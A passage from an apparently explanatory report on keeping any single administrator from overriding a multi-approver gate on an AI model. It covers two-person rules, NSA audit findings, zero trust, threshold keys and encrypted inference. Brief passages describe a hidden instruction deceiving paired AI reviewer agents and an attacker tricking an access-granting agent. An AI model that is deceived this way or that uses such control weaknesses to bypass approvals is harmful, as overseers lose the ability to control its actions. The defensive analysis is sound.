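| Administrators | One person needed | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
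| 20, independent | 18.2% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 5, independent | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 20, with a 2% common cause | 19.8% | 3.7% | 2.1% |
| 5, with a 2% common cause | 6.8% | 2.1% | 2.0% |

Requiring more people or having fewer administrators greatly reduces the risk when there is no common cause, but neither measure can bring it below 2 percent when there is one. A company that already has a two-person rule and few administrators should therefore make those administrators more independent of each other before it requires a third person.

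A shared boss is the most familiar common cause. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager or from a senior colleague standing at their desk, and that the system "is of little value" if people cannot say no. They recommend letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of the approvals.

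Shared workstation management causes a similar problem. In a large organisation, everyone in a multi-party approval often uses workstations managed by one central team, and an intruder who takes over one may be able to take over many. Google's engineers found that giving staff a second, more secure workstation was expensive and hard to maintain. They propose that the person making a very risky request should also confirm it on a well-protected phone. This defends against an intruder who controls the workstations, but not against a dishonest employee, so they would also require a second person's approval.

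One person may also be able to use two accounts. An executive at the NSA gave an assistant the passwords to a profile on a classified system, and the assistant then did administrative work under the executive's name, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for the six months to March 2023. If both had been approvers, the assistant could have given both approvals. The defence is to tie each approval to a device or physical key that the approver carries, though the approver can lend that too.

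AI agents raise the same difficulty. If one agent writes a change to the gate and another running the same model reviews it, a hidden instruction that deceives the first may well deceive the second, so they should not count as two parties. An agent can still be a useful extra reviewer, provided its approval does not replace a person's.

The two keys should therefore be in different administrative domains. An administrative domain is the set of systems that one person or one chain of command can alter. Two engineers who share a manager, a sign-in system and a type of laptop are in the same domain for most purposes.

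### The NSA's two-person rule

After Snowden copied its documents, the NSA had a strong motive to divide its administrators' powers, and far more money and expertise than most companies. It drew up 40 measures, called Secure-the-Net, and its director wanted them all in place by June 2015. That month the agency told Congress it had completed 34.

From the 40 measures, the Pentagon's inspector general then chose seven that concerned privileged access and seemed to carry the most risk. Its staff visited four NSA sites in 2016 and judged two of the measures effective, two partly effective and three not effective. The results were published that August in the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The report was classified until 2017, and the public version has many deletions.

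| Measure | Result | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| New model for system administration | Effective | Separate tiers with different levels of access |
| Count of system administrators | Effective | A review of who needed privileged access, and removal of some rights |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partial | Unlocked server racks at three sites and no guidance on managing keys |
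| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partial | Incomplete coverage of high-risk users |
| Monitoring of privileged users | Not effective | Incomplete use of the monitoring technology |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective | A steady rise after the agency's initial count |
| Fewer people authorized to move data on removable media | Not effective | A rise over the following year |

The NSA two-person rule that the auditors examined governed entry to rooms. It would hinder someone trying to remove a disk, but not an administrator working over the network. Dual authorization for commands is a separate control, and if a company copied only the NSA's rule for its machine rooms, anyone with a remote root login could still alter the gate alone.

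An organisation can easily report progress it hasn't made in reducing the number of privileged users. Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access. Officials had kept the number in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had when the auditors asked for it. In 2013 the agency withdrew some users' rights and made them reapply. This gave it its first usable count, but it treated the count as a reduction when it should have used it as the starting point. The number of privileged users then kept growing, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General.

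The auditors blamed the lack of an overall strategy. The NSA had not decided in advance what would count as completing a measure, and it sometimes wrote the supporting report after declaring the measure complete.

The NSA agreed with all the recommendations but disputed some of the criticism. It said that it had taken quick, tactical steps because the danger was urgent, and that the report wrongly implied an agency could eliminate insider risk. The auditors accepted that the situation was fluid and that some risk would always remain, but held that the agency could have done more. When FCW's *Watchdog* covered the declassified audit in June 2017, the agency told the publication that it ran one of the world's most complicated computing environments and had kept improving its controls.

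That is a reasonable defence, and a company protecting one gate has an easier job. The auditors also picked the riskiest measures and did not choose the sites as a statistical sample, so their results do not represent all 40. But in July 2019, the NSA's own inspector general reported that data centres and equipment rooms still lacked proper two-person controls, according to Defense One's *The NSA Is Behind Schedule on Surveillance-Abuse Controls*. The NSA Office of the Inspector General repeated the finding in its report for the six months to March 2022, and its next report, to September 2022, again listed two-person controls as "not properly implemented".

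Starting with the next report, the inspector general listed significant unfinished recommendations only by date and number, without describing them. The agency may have fixed its two-person controls since 2022, but an outsider can't tell from the list.

In 2023 the NSA Office of the Inspector General rated nine areas of the agency's information security on a five-level scale, on which level 4 counts as effective. No area reached level 4, and identity and access management was at level 3. An accounting firm repeated the review for the period to 31 May 2025, using a different set of categories. It made 13 findings, which it attributed to managers not consistently implementing and enforcing security policies, and concluded that the overall programme was still not effective (NSA Office of the Inspector General, *Semiannual Report to Congress*, 2025).

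These ratings cover much more than administrators, so they can't show whether one person could still alter a sensitive system alone. But they make it unwise to assume that the problems of 2016 were temporary and caused by haste. A company that adopts a two-person rule should regularly test it by having someone try to make a harmless change alone. It should also keep count of the people who could make changes alone, and preferably publish that count.

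### What the division costs

Google reports more success than the NSA, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Google was describing its own check, while outside auditors inspected the NSA. Google also started with advantages. Most of its teams already shared one system for storing, reviewing, building and deploying code, and its engineers were used to having colleagues review their work. It began with volunteers who saw an immediate benefit, and later made someone in each product group responsible for adopting the check. The NSA had to change many different systems at once, during a crisis.

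Staff are the largest cost for a small company. Keeping one administrator on duty at all hours takes about five employees, if each works some 1,700 of the year's 8,760 hours, and keeping two on duty takes about ten. The company can avoid most of the added cost by having the second person on call, but repairs at night must wait until that person wakes up and reads the request. A second approver who is tired and barely understands the command adds delay without much protection.

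Reviewing the gate itself takes a second engineer only 24 hours a year if the company releases a new version every month and each review takes two hours. Reviewing the rest of the trusted computing base takes longer, because the two-person rule also has to cover changes to the operating system, the cluster software and the build pipeline. Running the gate on its own machine with little other software reduces the number of changes that need two people.

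Barrett and colleagues recommend sorting systems by how much damage misuse could do and reserving the strictest controls for the most sensitive ones. They note that finer controls are harder to manage and that engineers lose time waiting for approval. The company might require two people for changes to the gate, the model server and their logs, but let one engineer repair the public website. It would then have to check that nobody could use the website's machines to reach the gate.

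A company with only three engineers probably can't find two who are independent of each other. It could give one of the keys to an outside firm, which could approve changes to the gate but not make them. The firm would be in a separate administrative domain, with its own managers and devices. But the company would depend on the firm to respond when a repair was urgent, and would have to make sure that none of its own engineers could remove the firm's key.

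## Does zero trust remove the need to trust administrators?

A two-person rule limits what administrators can do with their rights, while zero trust limits when they have those rights. Under zero trust, the system checks every request afresh and doesn't grant access just because a request comes from inside the network. The name suggests that a company could stop relying on its administrators' honesty.

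*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert et al., 2020), which NIST published as SP 800-207, gives the standard description of zero trust. It contrasts zero trust with perimeter defense, where an intruder who gets past the firewall can move around freely, just as anyone who has passed airport security can walk to any gate. Zero trust assumes that an attacker is already inside and moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each thing worth protecting. John Kindervag coined the term at the research firm Forrester, but the US Defense Department and an industry group called the Jericho Forum had worked on the idea earlier.

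### One administrator's request

The design has three central parts. The policy engine decides whether to grant access. The policy administrator, which is a program despite its name, carries out the decision. The enforcement point sits in front of the protected machine and admits or blocks connections.

Suppose an engineer has to install a new release of the 3-of-5 gate:

1. The engineer signs in through the identity provider, the service that confirms who staff are, and asks for access to the gate's machine to install that release.
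2. The policy engine gathers evidence. The identity provider reports who is asking, the system that manages laptops reports whether this one has its security updates, and the release schedule shows whether the job exists.
3. The engine applies its rules to the evidence and logs its decision.
4. If the answer is yes, the policy administrator issues a credential that works only on this machine and expires after 30 minutes. It also tells the enforcement point to open the connection.
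5. The enforcement point monitors the session. It closes the connection when the time runs out, or earlier if the engine withdraws its approval.

Engineers call this just-in-time access, because the rights exist only while someone needs them. The company chooses the schedule and the 30 minutes, but Rose and colleagues ask for access to be granted session by session, with the fewest rights the task needs and no automatic access to anything else. They describe this as an ideal that few organisations will meet in full, and they accept that a check made "sometime recently" may be enough for some transactions.

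Write u for the evidence about the user, d for the evidence about the device and j for the evidence about the job. Let R be the engine's rule, which gives 1 for yes and 0 for no. The connection opens only if

R(u, d, j) = 1.

### What the gate gains

The clearest benefit of zero trust is that nobody needs permanent root access. If five engineers hold root all year, their accounts can open the gate's machine for a total of 5 × 8,760 = 43,800 account-hours. If they get root only for twelve half-hour releases and 30 hours of repairs, the total falls to 36 account-hours, a reduction by a factor of about 1,200. A copied credential would almost always have expired by the time a thief tried to use it.

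But the figure makes the design look safer than it is, because a thief who controls the engineer's account and laptop can simply request access. Rose and colleagues concede that an attacker with valid credentials, or a malicious insider, may still reach anything the account is allowed to access. A second person should therefore approve each request for root on the gate's machine. Zero trust makes this approval step easy to add, but none of NIST's seven tenets requires it.

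Zero trust also limits what an attacker can reach with a stolen account. On a traditional internal network, someone who took over a website engineer's account could at least connect to the gate's machine and look for a weakness. Under zero trust, the enforcement point refuses that connection.

Each session also leaves a record of the person, the device, the job and the time. An investigator can compare these records with the release schedule and ask about any root session without a matching job.

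Zero trust would have only partly helped Opexus. A shared database password would have worked only for an approved person on an approved device, and short-lived credentials would have limited how long Muneeb Akhter could stay connected. But the policy engine could have cut him off immediately only if someone had recorded that he was fired, and Opexus had prepared only for his brother's dismissal.

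The enforcement point controls access to the machine but not what an engineer does after logging in. An engineer given root for 30 minutes can alter the gate, and the change remains after the credential expires. The company can let engineers perform a few narrow actions instead of logging in as root, or rebuild the machine from the approved release after every session.

### Whoever configures the policy engine

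Rose and colleagues list subversion of the decision process first among the threats to a zero-trust design. They call the policy engine and policy administrator "the key components of the entire enterprise" because no connection opens without them. Anyone who can configure the policy engine's rules may be able to make unapproved changes, and a compromised policy administrator could open connections that should stay closed.

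They recommend configuring and monitoring both components properly, logging every configuration change and making it subject to audit. They also recommend the strictest access rules for the tools that store policies, allowing access only from dedicated administrator accounts. This reduces the number of people who can change the rules, but those people have much the same power over the gate as root had. Logs and audits, like the alerts about Google's emergency flag, mostly catch a bad change after it has taken effect.

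The engine's rules are also only one way to obtain a false yes. Somebody who controls the evidence can leave the rules alone.

| Rights over | Power over the gate | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The policy engine's rules (R) | Grant anyone access to the gate's machine | Two people for every rule change, and a copy of the rules held elsewhere |
| The identity provider (u) | Sign in as an engineer and as the second approver | Two people to register or replace an approver's physical key |
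| Laptop management (d) | Pass an unsafe laptop as safe, or change the software on every engineer's laptop | Separate, independently managed devices for approvers |
| The job schedule (j) | Invent a reason for access | A second approver who confirms the job with the team that asked for it |
| The policy administrator or enforcement point | Open a connection that the engine refused | An outside comparison of connections with the engine's decisions |

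As with Kubernetes' admission rules, the software that enforces these two-person rules must be somewhere that the administrators it restrains cannot edit.

Rose and colleagues warn that a whole organisation could stop working if an operational error makes the engine or policy administrator unreachable, and they suggest running copies in several places. A break-glass account kept for such an outage would bypass all of these checks if it works without the engine.

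### BeyondCorp and BeyondProd

Google built BeyondCorp, its version of zero trust, after concluding that some staff credentials would be stolen whatever it did. According to Brewer and Venables's *A unified and proven Zero Trust system with BeyondCorp and BeyondProd*, BeyondCorp abolished the privileged office network. Access depends on the user and the device, and an employee in a café faces the same checks as one at headquarters.

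BeyondProd applies the idea to programs. One service accepts a request from another based on the caller's identity and the origin of its code, not its place on the network. Google's deployment check supplies the evidence about the code. According to Google Cloud's description of its infrastructure, last updated in June 2024, only machines running the intended software can get the credentials for its production network.

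Google also uses short-lived tickets to limit what a trusted service can do. When Gmail looks up a user's contacts, it presents a ticket showing that it is acting for that user, and the contacts service can return only that user's data. With a standing permission, Gmail could request anybody's contacts at any time. The 3-of-5 service could use similar tickets. If the model server required a ticket naming one approved command, someone who stole the gate's credential could not use it to send other commands. The system that issued the tickets would then need as much protection as the gate.

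Google requires its own administrators to give a business justification for access to user data. Its access system can also require a second engineer to approve sensitive operations, and some of the most sensitive services, including the one that controls its clusters, run on dedicated machines. These controls depend on a central identity service and one company-wide set of identities. The people who maintain the service and identities are fewer than the engineers they restrain, but a corrupt maintainer could affect far more systems than one of those engineers could.

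Brewer and Venables call the idea that zero trust means trusting nothing "mostly incorrect". In their view, the danger is implicit trust in any single component, so an organisation should establish trust in several ways and keep checking it. By that standard, a policy engine that one person can reconfigure is a failure of zero trust.

### The Pentagon's 2027 deadline

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War (DoW), is trying to make the same change across far more varied systems. A December 2021 law required it to write a zero-trust strategy, which appeared in October 2022. DefenseScoop reports that the department's ordinary computer systems, on unclassified and secret networks, must achieve 91 "target level" outcomes by the end of fiscal 2027 (30 September 2027). A further 61 outcomes make up the advanced level, due by fiscal 2032.

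Operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, has separate lists of 84 and 21 outcomes. Slides from the department's chief information officer (DoW CIO, 2025) give notional dates of fiscal 2030 and 2033 for these. Harper (2026), in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*, describes the 2027 deadline as self-imposed and reports that it still stood in late November 2026.

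The law requires policies on least privilege that cover system and network administrators, along with monitoring and logging of users' behaviour. A department memo on identity systems, reissued in December 2025 according to MeriTalk, is also meant to fix problems with separation of duties in systems that matter for financial reporting. These requirements should leave administrators with fewer rights, but they don't amount to dual authorization, because an administrator whose job includes changing the policy engine can satisfy least privilege and still change it alone.

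The progress audited so far is in plans and policies. *Audit of the DoD's Compliance* (2025), by the department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), examined 11 of the 45 plans that component organisations were supposed to produce and found that seven contained everything the law required. The department had also not finished its policies for weapon systems and operational technology. The audit does not establish whether any administrator has lost a standing login.

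Some organisations told the auditors that they had to identify all their equipment before they could plan. Civilian agencies have similar trouble. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 22 of them. GAO's *Cybersecurity*, published in November 2026, found that only five had plans that addressed all the selected federal guidance, including the guidance to identify the people and equipment on their systems. This step matters for controlling administrators because an agency can't write a sound rule for an account it doesn't know about.

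In November 2026, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's network, was still looking for a company to prototype an enterprise-wide identity system. The agency calls the system "the critical first layer" of its zero-trust design (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*), which is a good reason to ask who will administer it.

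The same month, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026) reported that staff had discovered an intrusion during a system upgrade. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026) reported that no mission-critical or classified systems were affected. The breach is a poor test of zero trust because the department has not yet reached its target level. But the discovery during an upgrade suggests that routine monitoring, on which zero trust relies heavily, had missed the intruders. Experts quoted in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) describe zero trust as a moving target rather than an end state.

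Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, DISA's director, told a conference in November that operating such a system is "non-trivial" and that staff need training for it. He also wants to automate configuration changes and use AI agents for defence, because people can't keep pace with attackers who use AI. An agent that changes the policy engine's rules would be an administrator of everything the engine protects. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick such an agent into granting access, and that an agent may need only a stored key to sign in, while a person needs two factors.

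Stanton told Harper that the defences against an AI system gaining access are the same whether or not anyone intended the intrusion. That is reasonable for an agent trying to get in from outside, but it does not cover one that already has permission to rewrite the rules. Such an agent needs narrow rights, and a person needs to approve each change it makes.

### How much trust is left

DoD OIG lists "never trust, always verify" as one of the basic assumptions of zero trust. The phrase is accurate about the network. The gate's trusted computing base no longer includes the office network or most of the machines on it, because being connected to them no longer gives anyone access. It now includes the policy engine, the policy administrator, the enforcement point and the laptop-management system, and the identity provider is more important than before.

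Zero trust may barely change the number of people who can override the gate on their own. Suppose five engineers have root on the gate's machine and four identity administrators can sign in as any of them, for a total of nine people. Under zero trust, the engineers need a second person to approve each session, so they can no longer override the gate alone. The four identity administrators still can, because any of them could pose as both the engineer and the approver. If three people maintain the policy engine, they can too, which brings the total to seven. Those seven may also be able to open every other system in the company, whereas the five engineers could open only one machine.

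Requiring two people for changes to the engine and the identity provider would remove most of the seven, but not whoever has root on the machines that run those services.

A better arrangement for a gate is to require two separate engines to agree. The company would run one, and an outside firm with its own identity provider would run the other. With R₁ and R₂ for their decisions, the gate's machine would accept a session only if

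R₁ × R₂ = 1.

No administrator of either engine could then grant access alone. If each engine works 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, at least one would be down for about 17 hours a year, and nobody could repair the gate during those hours without an emergency route. The company would also have to put the cloud account that rents the gate's machine under both parties' control, because the account's owner could otherwise replace the machine without either engine's approval.

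## Can cryptography do better than a check, without special hardware?

Two separate policy engines make an override harder, but each only returns yes or no, and someone with root on the gate's machine can make the gate ignore both results. Cryptography can create a different obstacle by withholding a key that the machine needs to decrypt the model. An administrator who deletes the code that requests the key still has only an encrypted file, which no software change can turn into a working model without the key.

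If one person held that key, they could act alone. Threshold cryptography prevents this by splitting the key so that only a quorum of holders can use it.

### Splitting a key among five approvers

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key. It works because three points determine a parabola but two points don't. The dealer, who splits the key, chooses a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each approver one other point on it. Any three approvers can then reconstruct the curve and read off the secret.

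Real keys are enormous numbers, but small ones work the same way. Let the secret be 7, and do all the arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The dealer picks two more numbers at random, here 3 and 2, and uses

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x² (mod 11).

| Approver (x) | 7 + 3x + 2x² | Share (remainder) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 21 | 10 |
| 3 | 34 | 1 |
| 4 | 51 | 7 |
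| 5 | 72 | 6 |

Approvers 1 and 3 happen to hold the same number. This does no harm, because a share counts only together with its holder's position.

To recover the secret, approvers 1, 2 and 3 need f(0). For every curve of this kind,

f(0) = 3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3).

Their shares give 3 × 1 − 3 × 10 + 1 = −26, and adding 33, a multiple of 11, gives 7. Other groups of three use different multipliers, which anyone can calculate from the holders' positions.

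Suppose only approvers 1 and 2 cooperate. If y is the missing third share, the secret is 3 × 1 − 3 × 10 + y, which is the same as y + 6 modulo 11. Each of the eleven possible values of y gives a different secret, and all are equally likely, so the two approvers know no more about the secret than a stranger would, and a faster computer wouldn't help them. A real system replaces 11 with a prime number larger than any possible key.

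The dealer is a weak point because the dealer has seen the whole key and may have kept it. *HE-OFT* (2026), a method for several organisations to fine-tune a model together, has no dealer. Each party creates its own share, the parties combine public values derived from the shares into one public key, and nobody assembles the whole secret key.

Splitting a key also means that an administrator with root can't restore lost access by editing a file, as they could with an ordinary gate. If an office fire destroys three of the five shares, whatever the key protected is lost. The company can keep sealed copies of the shares in other places, but each copy increases the risk of theft.

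When an approver leaves, the others can replace the shares without changing the key. They add to f a random curve that is zero at x = 0, which changes every share but leaves the secret at 7. The departed approver's old share can't be combined with the new ones to recover the key. The remaining approvers have to delete their old shares, since any three old shares still reveal the key.

### Locking the model's weights

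HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys for other software, uses Shamir's method. *HashiCorp Vault* (2026), an engineer's lab notes, records a default of five shares and a threshold of three. According to HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal*, a Vault server starts in a sealed state, in which it can find its data but cannot decrypt it. The holders enter their shares one at a time and can do so from different computers. Once they have entered enough shares, the server stays unsealed until someone seals it again, it restarts, or its storage fails.

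One operator can seal the server, for example after discovering an intruder, but unsealing it takes a quorum. HashiCorp concedes that entering shares by hand makes automation difficult, and suggests that most users will prefer to let a trusted device or service unseal the server at startup. Whoever controls that device or service can then unseal the server without the five holders.

The company in the example could encrypt its model's weights and split the key among the five approvers. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a suitable file format. It encrypts each block of weights with a separate key and protects those keys with a master key, so a thief who copies the file gets nothing usable. A remote service called a key broker can release the master key after checking a policy, and the design assumes the broker is trustworthy. But the broker is another check that its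 own administrators can change. Splitting the master key would avoid depending on the broker.

The extra work is modest. In one of the two software frameworks that Zhu and colleagues tried, a model with 32 billion weights took 95 seconds to load from an encrypted file and 41 seconds from an ordinary one.

The protection ends when the model starts, because the software decrypts each block the first time it needs it and keeps the readable version in memory, where root can copy it. HashiCorp's *Security model* likewise does not cover an attacker who can inspect the memory of a running Vault. Once three approvals have unlocked the weights, any number of commands can use them, including commands that nobody approved. If the model serves the public all day, its weights stay in memory the whole time. Locking the file still protects the weights in backups, on discarded disks and in transit.

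A split key works better for something the company rarely uses. The company could keep a version of the model without safeguards in a separate locked file and load it on an isolated machine only for approved sessions. Between sessions, nobody could run that version without three approvers. During a session, someone with root on the isolated machine could still copy it. Someone with root on the ordinary model server might copy the ordinary weights and retrain them to remove the safeguards, without touching the locked file.

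### Verifying the quorum where the command takes effect

A second signature check at the model server, using its own copy of the key list, helps most when different people administer the two machines. Suppose five engineers at the company have root on the gate, and six others, at a hosting firm, have root on the model server. If only the gate checks signatures, any of the eleven can override the rule alone. If the server checks them too, only the six at the hosting firm can. The gate is then no longer part of the trusted computing base and is just a convenient place to collect signatures. The hosting firm has to get the key list by a route that the gate's administrators don't control, because otherwise those administrators could substitute their own keys.

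The six administrators remain a risk because the model runs on a machine they control. Cryptocurrency wallets like Bybit's avoid this problem because thousands of separately run computers verify the signatures before any money moves, so the thieves who robbed Bybit had to deceive the signers instead. A company could hardly use this arrangement for a secret model, because every operator would need the weights.

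Cryptography can instead split the weights between two hosts so that neither has a usable copy. If a weight is 7, again modulo 11, one host might store a random number, such as 4, and the other the difference, 3. To multiply the weight by an input of 2, the first host computes 8 and the second computes 6. The sum is 14, which equals 7 × 2 and is 3 modulo 11. Neither host has enough information to recover the weight. If each host verifies the quorum before it takes part, overriding the rule requires an administrator from each.

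Multiplying by a known number is easy, but a language model also contains steps that don't split into sums, and the hosts have to exchange messages to compute them. *FuseFSS* (2026) makes those steps more efficient. It normally treats the weights as public and hides the users' inputs, but it can also work with divided weights. It is secure if at most one of the two hosts is corrupt and both follow the protocol. Systems of this kind also send a lot of data between the parties throughout each answer.

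### Making changes visible to outsiders

A public append-only log lets outsiders detect an administrator who alters past entries. The earlier defence was to send the latest digest of the gate's log to someone outside. A public log extends this by arranging its entries in a tree. The log's operator computes a digest of each entry, then of each pair of digests, and so on until one top digest remains. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of 1,048,576 entries, the operator needs to supply only 20 digests. Outside witnesses keep the top digest and check that each later version of the log still contains everything in the earlier one. They also compare digests with each other, in case the operator shows different logs to different people.

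Web browsers already depend on such logs. The companies that issue certificates for websites could once issue a false one unnoticed. Chrome and Safari now reject publicly issued certificates without evidence of logging, so a website's owner can search the logs for certificates nobody requested. An issuer can still create a false certificate but can't easily use it in secret.

The company could log each release of the gate, each change to the key list and each approved command. If the commands are confidential, it can combine each one with a random number and publish a digest of the result. The model server could then refuse any command that lacks proof of logging, though an administrator of that server could still remove this check. The log makes it hard to alter or delete an entry unnoticed, but it can't prove that everything was logged.

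### Running a model on encrypted weights

The locked file fails because the host has to decrypt the weights before using them. Fully homomorphic encryption removes that need by letting a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result.

Most of this work on language models uses a scheme called CKKS. Bae, Cheon and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS*, describe its basic structure. Write z for the secret key. The encrypted form of a number x is a pair (a, b) such that

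a·z + b ≈ x.

In practice, a, b and z are long lists of whole numbers. The small error represented by the "≈" keeps anyone without z from solving for x.

Adding two pairs gives an encryption of the sum, and multiplying both parts of a pair by an ordinary number c gives an encryption of c·x. Multiplying two encrypted numbers is harder. If the second pair is (a′, b′),

(a·z + b)(a′·z + b′) = a·a′·z² + (a·b′ + a′·b)·z + b·b′.

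Multiplying two encrypted numbers gives a result with three parts instead of two, and the host has to take an extra step to reduce it to two. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) describes multiplication as taking substantially more computation than addition. Each multiplication also uses up part of a limited allowance. When the allowance runs out, the host has to refresh the encrypted number with a slow operation called bootstrapping.

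The approvers can decrypt a result without assembling the key. If they hold Shamir shares z₁ to z₅ of z, then z = 3z₁ − 3z₂ + z₃, as in the small example, and so

a·z + b = 3a·z₁ − 3a·z₂ + a·z₃ + b.

Each of the three approvers computes one term on their own device and adds a little random noise, so that no one can recover the share from the term. Whoever adds up the terms learns x but not z.

An authorization gate could use this as follows:

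1. The approvers' devices jointly create a public key. The company encrypts the weights with it and destroys the readable copies.
2. A member of staff encrypts a command with the same public key and sends it to the host.
3. The host runs the model and obtains an encrypted answer.
4. If three approvers agree, their devices send partial decryptions of that answer to the person who asked.

An administrator with root on the host sees only encrypted weights, commands and answers. Each answer also needs its own three approvals, so one approval can't serve for many commands, as it could with the locked file.

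The approvers have to know what they are decrypting. An encrypted answer and an encrypted piece of the weights both look like random numbers, so a dishonest host could submit a piece of the weights as an answer. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) state in *Cerium* that this type of encryption keeps data confidential but does not by itself guarantee that the server did the right computation. A second host with different administrators could repeat the computation, and the approvers' devices could refuse to decrypt unless the two encrypted answers matched. This doubles the computation. The host could instead supply a mathematical proof that it ran the right program, but this would also add a large computation.

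*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) mentions a known attack that recovers the key of schemes like CKKS from decrypted results. The decrypted answer should therefore go only to the person who asked, and not back to the host. The other protection is to add enough noise to the partial decryptions.

Threshold decryption works, at least on smaller problems. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) fitted a medical survival model to data from several sites, none of which could decrypt anything alone. Every coefficient matched the unencrypted calculation to within 1.73 × 10⁻¹². That system needs every site to decrypt. *HE-OFT* supports any threshold in theory, but its implementation also needs every participant. A gate that needed all five approvers would stop working if one of them lost a share, so a company would have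 to build and test the 3-of-5 version.

### How fast is encrypted inference?

Speeds have improved greatly since 2025, but nearly all the published measurements are for the easier task of hiding the user's prompt from a server that holds readable weights. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, explicitly leave the weights unprotected. So do Jayashankar and colleagues, who were the first to process an encrypted prompt with Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, which took 43 seconds. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has since halved that time.

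The table gives recent results. A token is a word or part of a word, and the H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI data centres.

| Model | Work done under encryption | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (110 million weights) | Reading one text | 15.0 seconds on one H100; 4.94 seconds on eight | You and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small (124 million) | Generating one token, after 4,630 seconds for the prompt | 544 seconds on one H100 | Kanpak and Unat |
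| Llama-3-8B (8 billion) | Reading a 128-token prompt | 366.4 seconds on one H100 | Fan and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B (8 billion) | Reading a 128-token prompt | 94.5 seconds on one H100; 21.6 seconds on eight of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 chips | You and colleagues |

An H100 working without encryption needs about 5 milliseconds to read Llama-3-8B's weights from memory once, since the weights occupy 16 gigabytes and the chip reads 3.35 terabytes a second. Encrypted prompt processing on one H100 takes nearly 20,000 times as long as that minimum. This is within the range that *LLM-Redactor* (2026) gives for full language models, a slowdown of 10,000 to 100,000 times.

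Generating text is much slower than reading it. At the speed in the table, GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, would need about 16 hours to generate a 100-token answer. For Llama-3-8B with a 32-token context, Kanpak and Unat calculate that bootstrapping alone would take 0.44 hours per token, or nearly two days for 100 tokens.

Their system is still the most relevant one for a gate, because it chooses each token under encryption and feeds it back into the model. In earlier systems, the user has to decrypt every token and send it back. With a split key, three approvers' devices would have to respond for each token. Involving the user at every step would save the server only 2.2 percent of its time. However, the encrypted model only approximates the original, and at some steps it picks a different token.

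Sending intermediate results to the user can also expose the weights. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) reports a run that took 1.86 hours to classify one encrypted DNA sequence with help from the user's computer. The paper warns that a determined user could recover the weights segment by segment from the intermediate results sent to that computer, and calls the model's confidentiality "operational rather than cryptographic".

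Hiding the weights from the host would make the model slower than any figure in the table. Most of its multiplications would then involve two encrypted numbers, which takes longer than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes encrypted weights as one of two common settings and notes that the choice affects speed. Bae and colleagues multiplied large square matrices with both sides encrypted in only 4 to 12 times as long as ordinary multiplication at high precision. But a model that generates one token at a time mostly multiplies a matrix by a single column of numbers, which benefits less from their method, and it would still need bootstrapping.

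Memory is another obstacle. Jayashankar and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B would need 112 terabytes in the form that encrypted computation requires. They reduced this more than a hundredfold by exploiting regularities in the readable weights, but encrypted weights look random, so the same compression would not work on them.

On these figures, a company could consider encrypted weights for a small classifier that outputs a label or a score. They are not yet feasible for a leading language model.

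Even fast cryptography would protect the model only if administrators could not get a readable copy elsewhere. The company trained the model in readable form on machines that had root accounts, and nobody can prove that every copy from that time is gone. If the company also serves the model to the public from an ordinary server, an administrator can take the weights from there, so encrypting a second copy does not protect them.

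### Hiding the program instead of the data

Another idea is to scramble the gate's program so thoroughly that no administrator can understand it or extract a secret from it. Cryptographers call this obfuscation. Ideally, the scrambled code would reveal nothing beyond what someone could learn from the program's inputs and outputs. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak and colleagues (2001) proved that no method can achieve this for every program.

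The proof uses two secret numbers, α and β, and two small programs. Program C outputs β if its input is α, and otherwise outputs 0. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β. Someone who has C's code, however scrambled, can give it to D and get a 1. The scrambled code therefore reveals something that testing from outside does not, since a person who can only submit inputs would have to guess α and in practice would see only zeros.

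The same paper defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always produce the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2020 how to achieve this under assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years, but their construction was far too slow for a language model.

Neither kind of obfuscation stops an administrator from replacing the gate. Someone with root can delete the scrambled program and install one that forwards everything, without understanding the original. Obfuscation would help only if the program contained something the replacement lacked, such as the model's weights, and answered only commands with three valid signatures. The weaker kind of obfuscation doesn't guarantee in general that weights inside a program stay secret. Even with perfect obfuscation,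 an administrator could save a copy of the program, set the clock back and rerun an old approved command repeatedly, because the program has no memory that root can't reset.

### What special hardware changes

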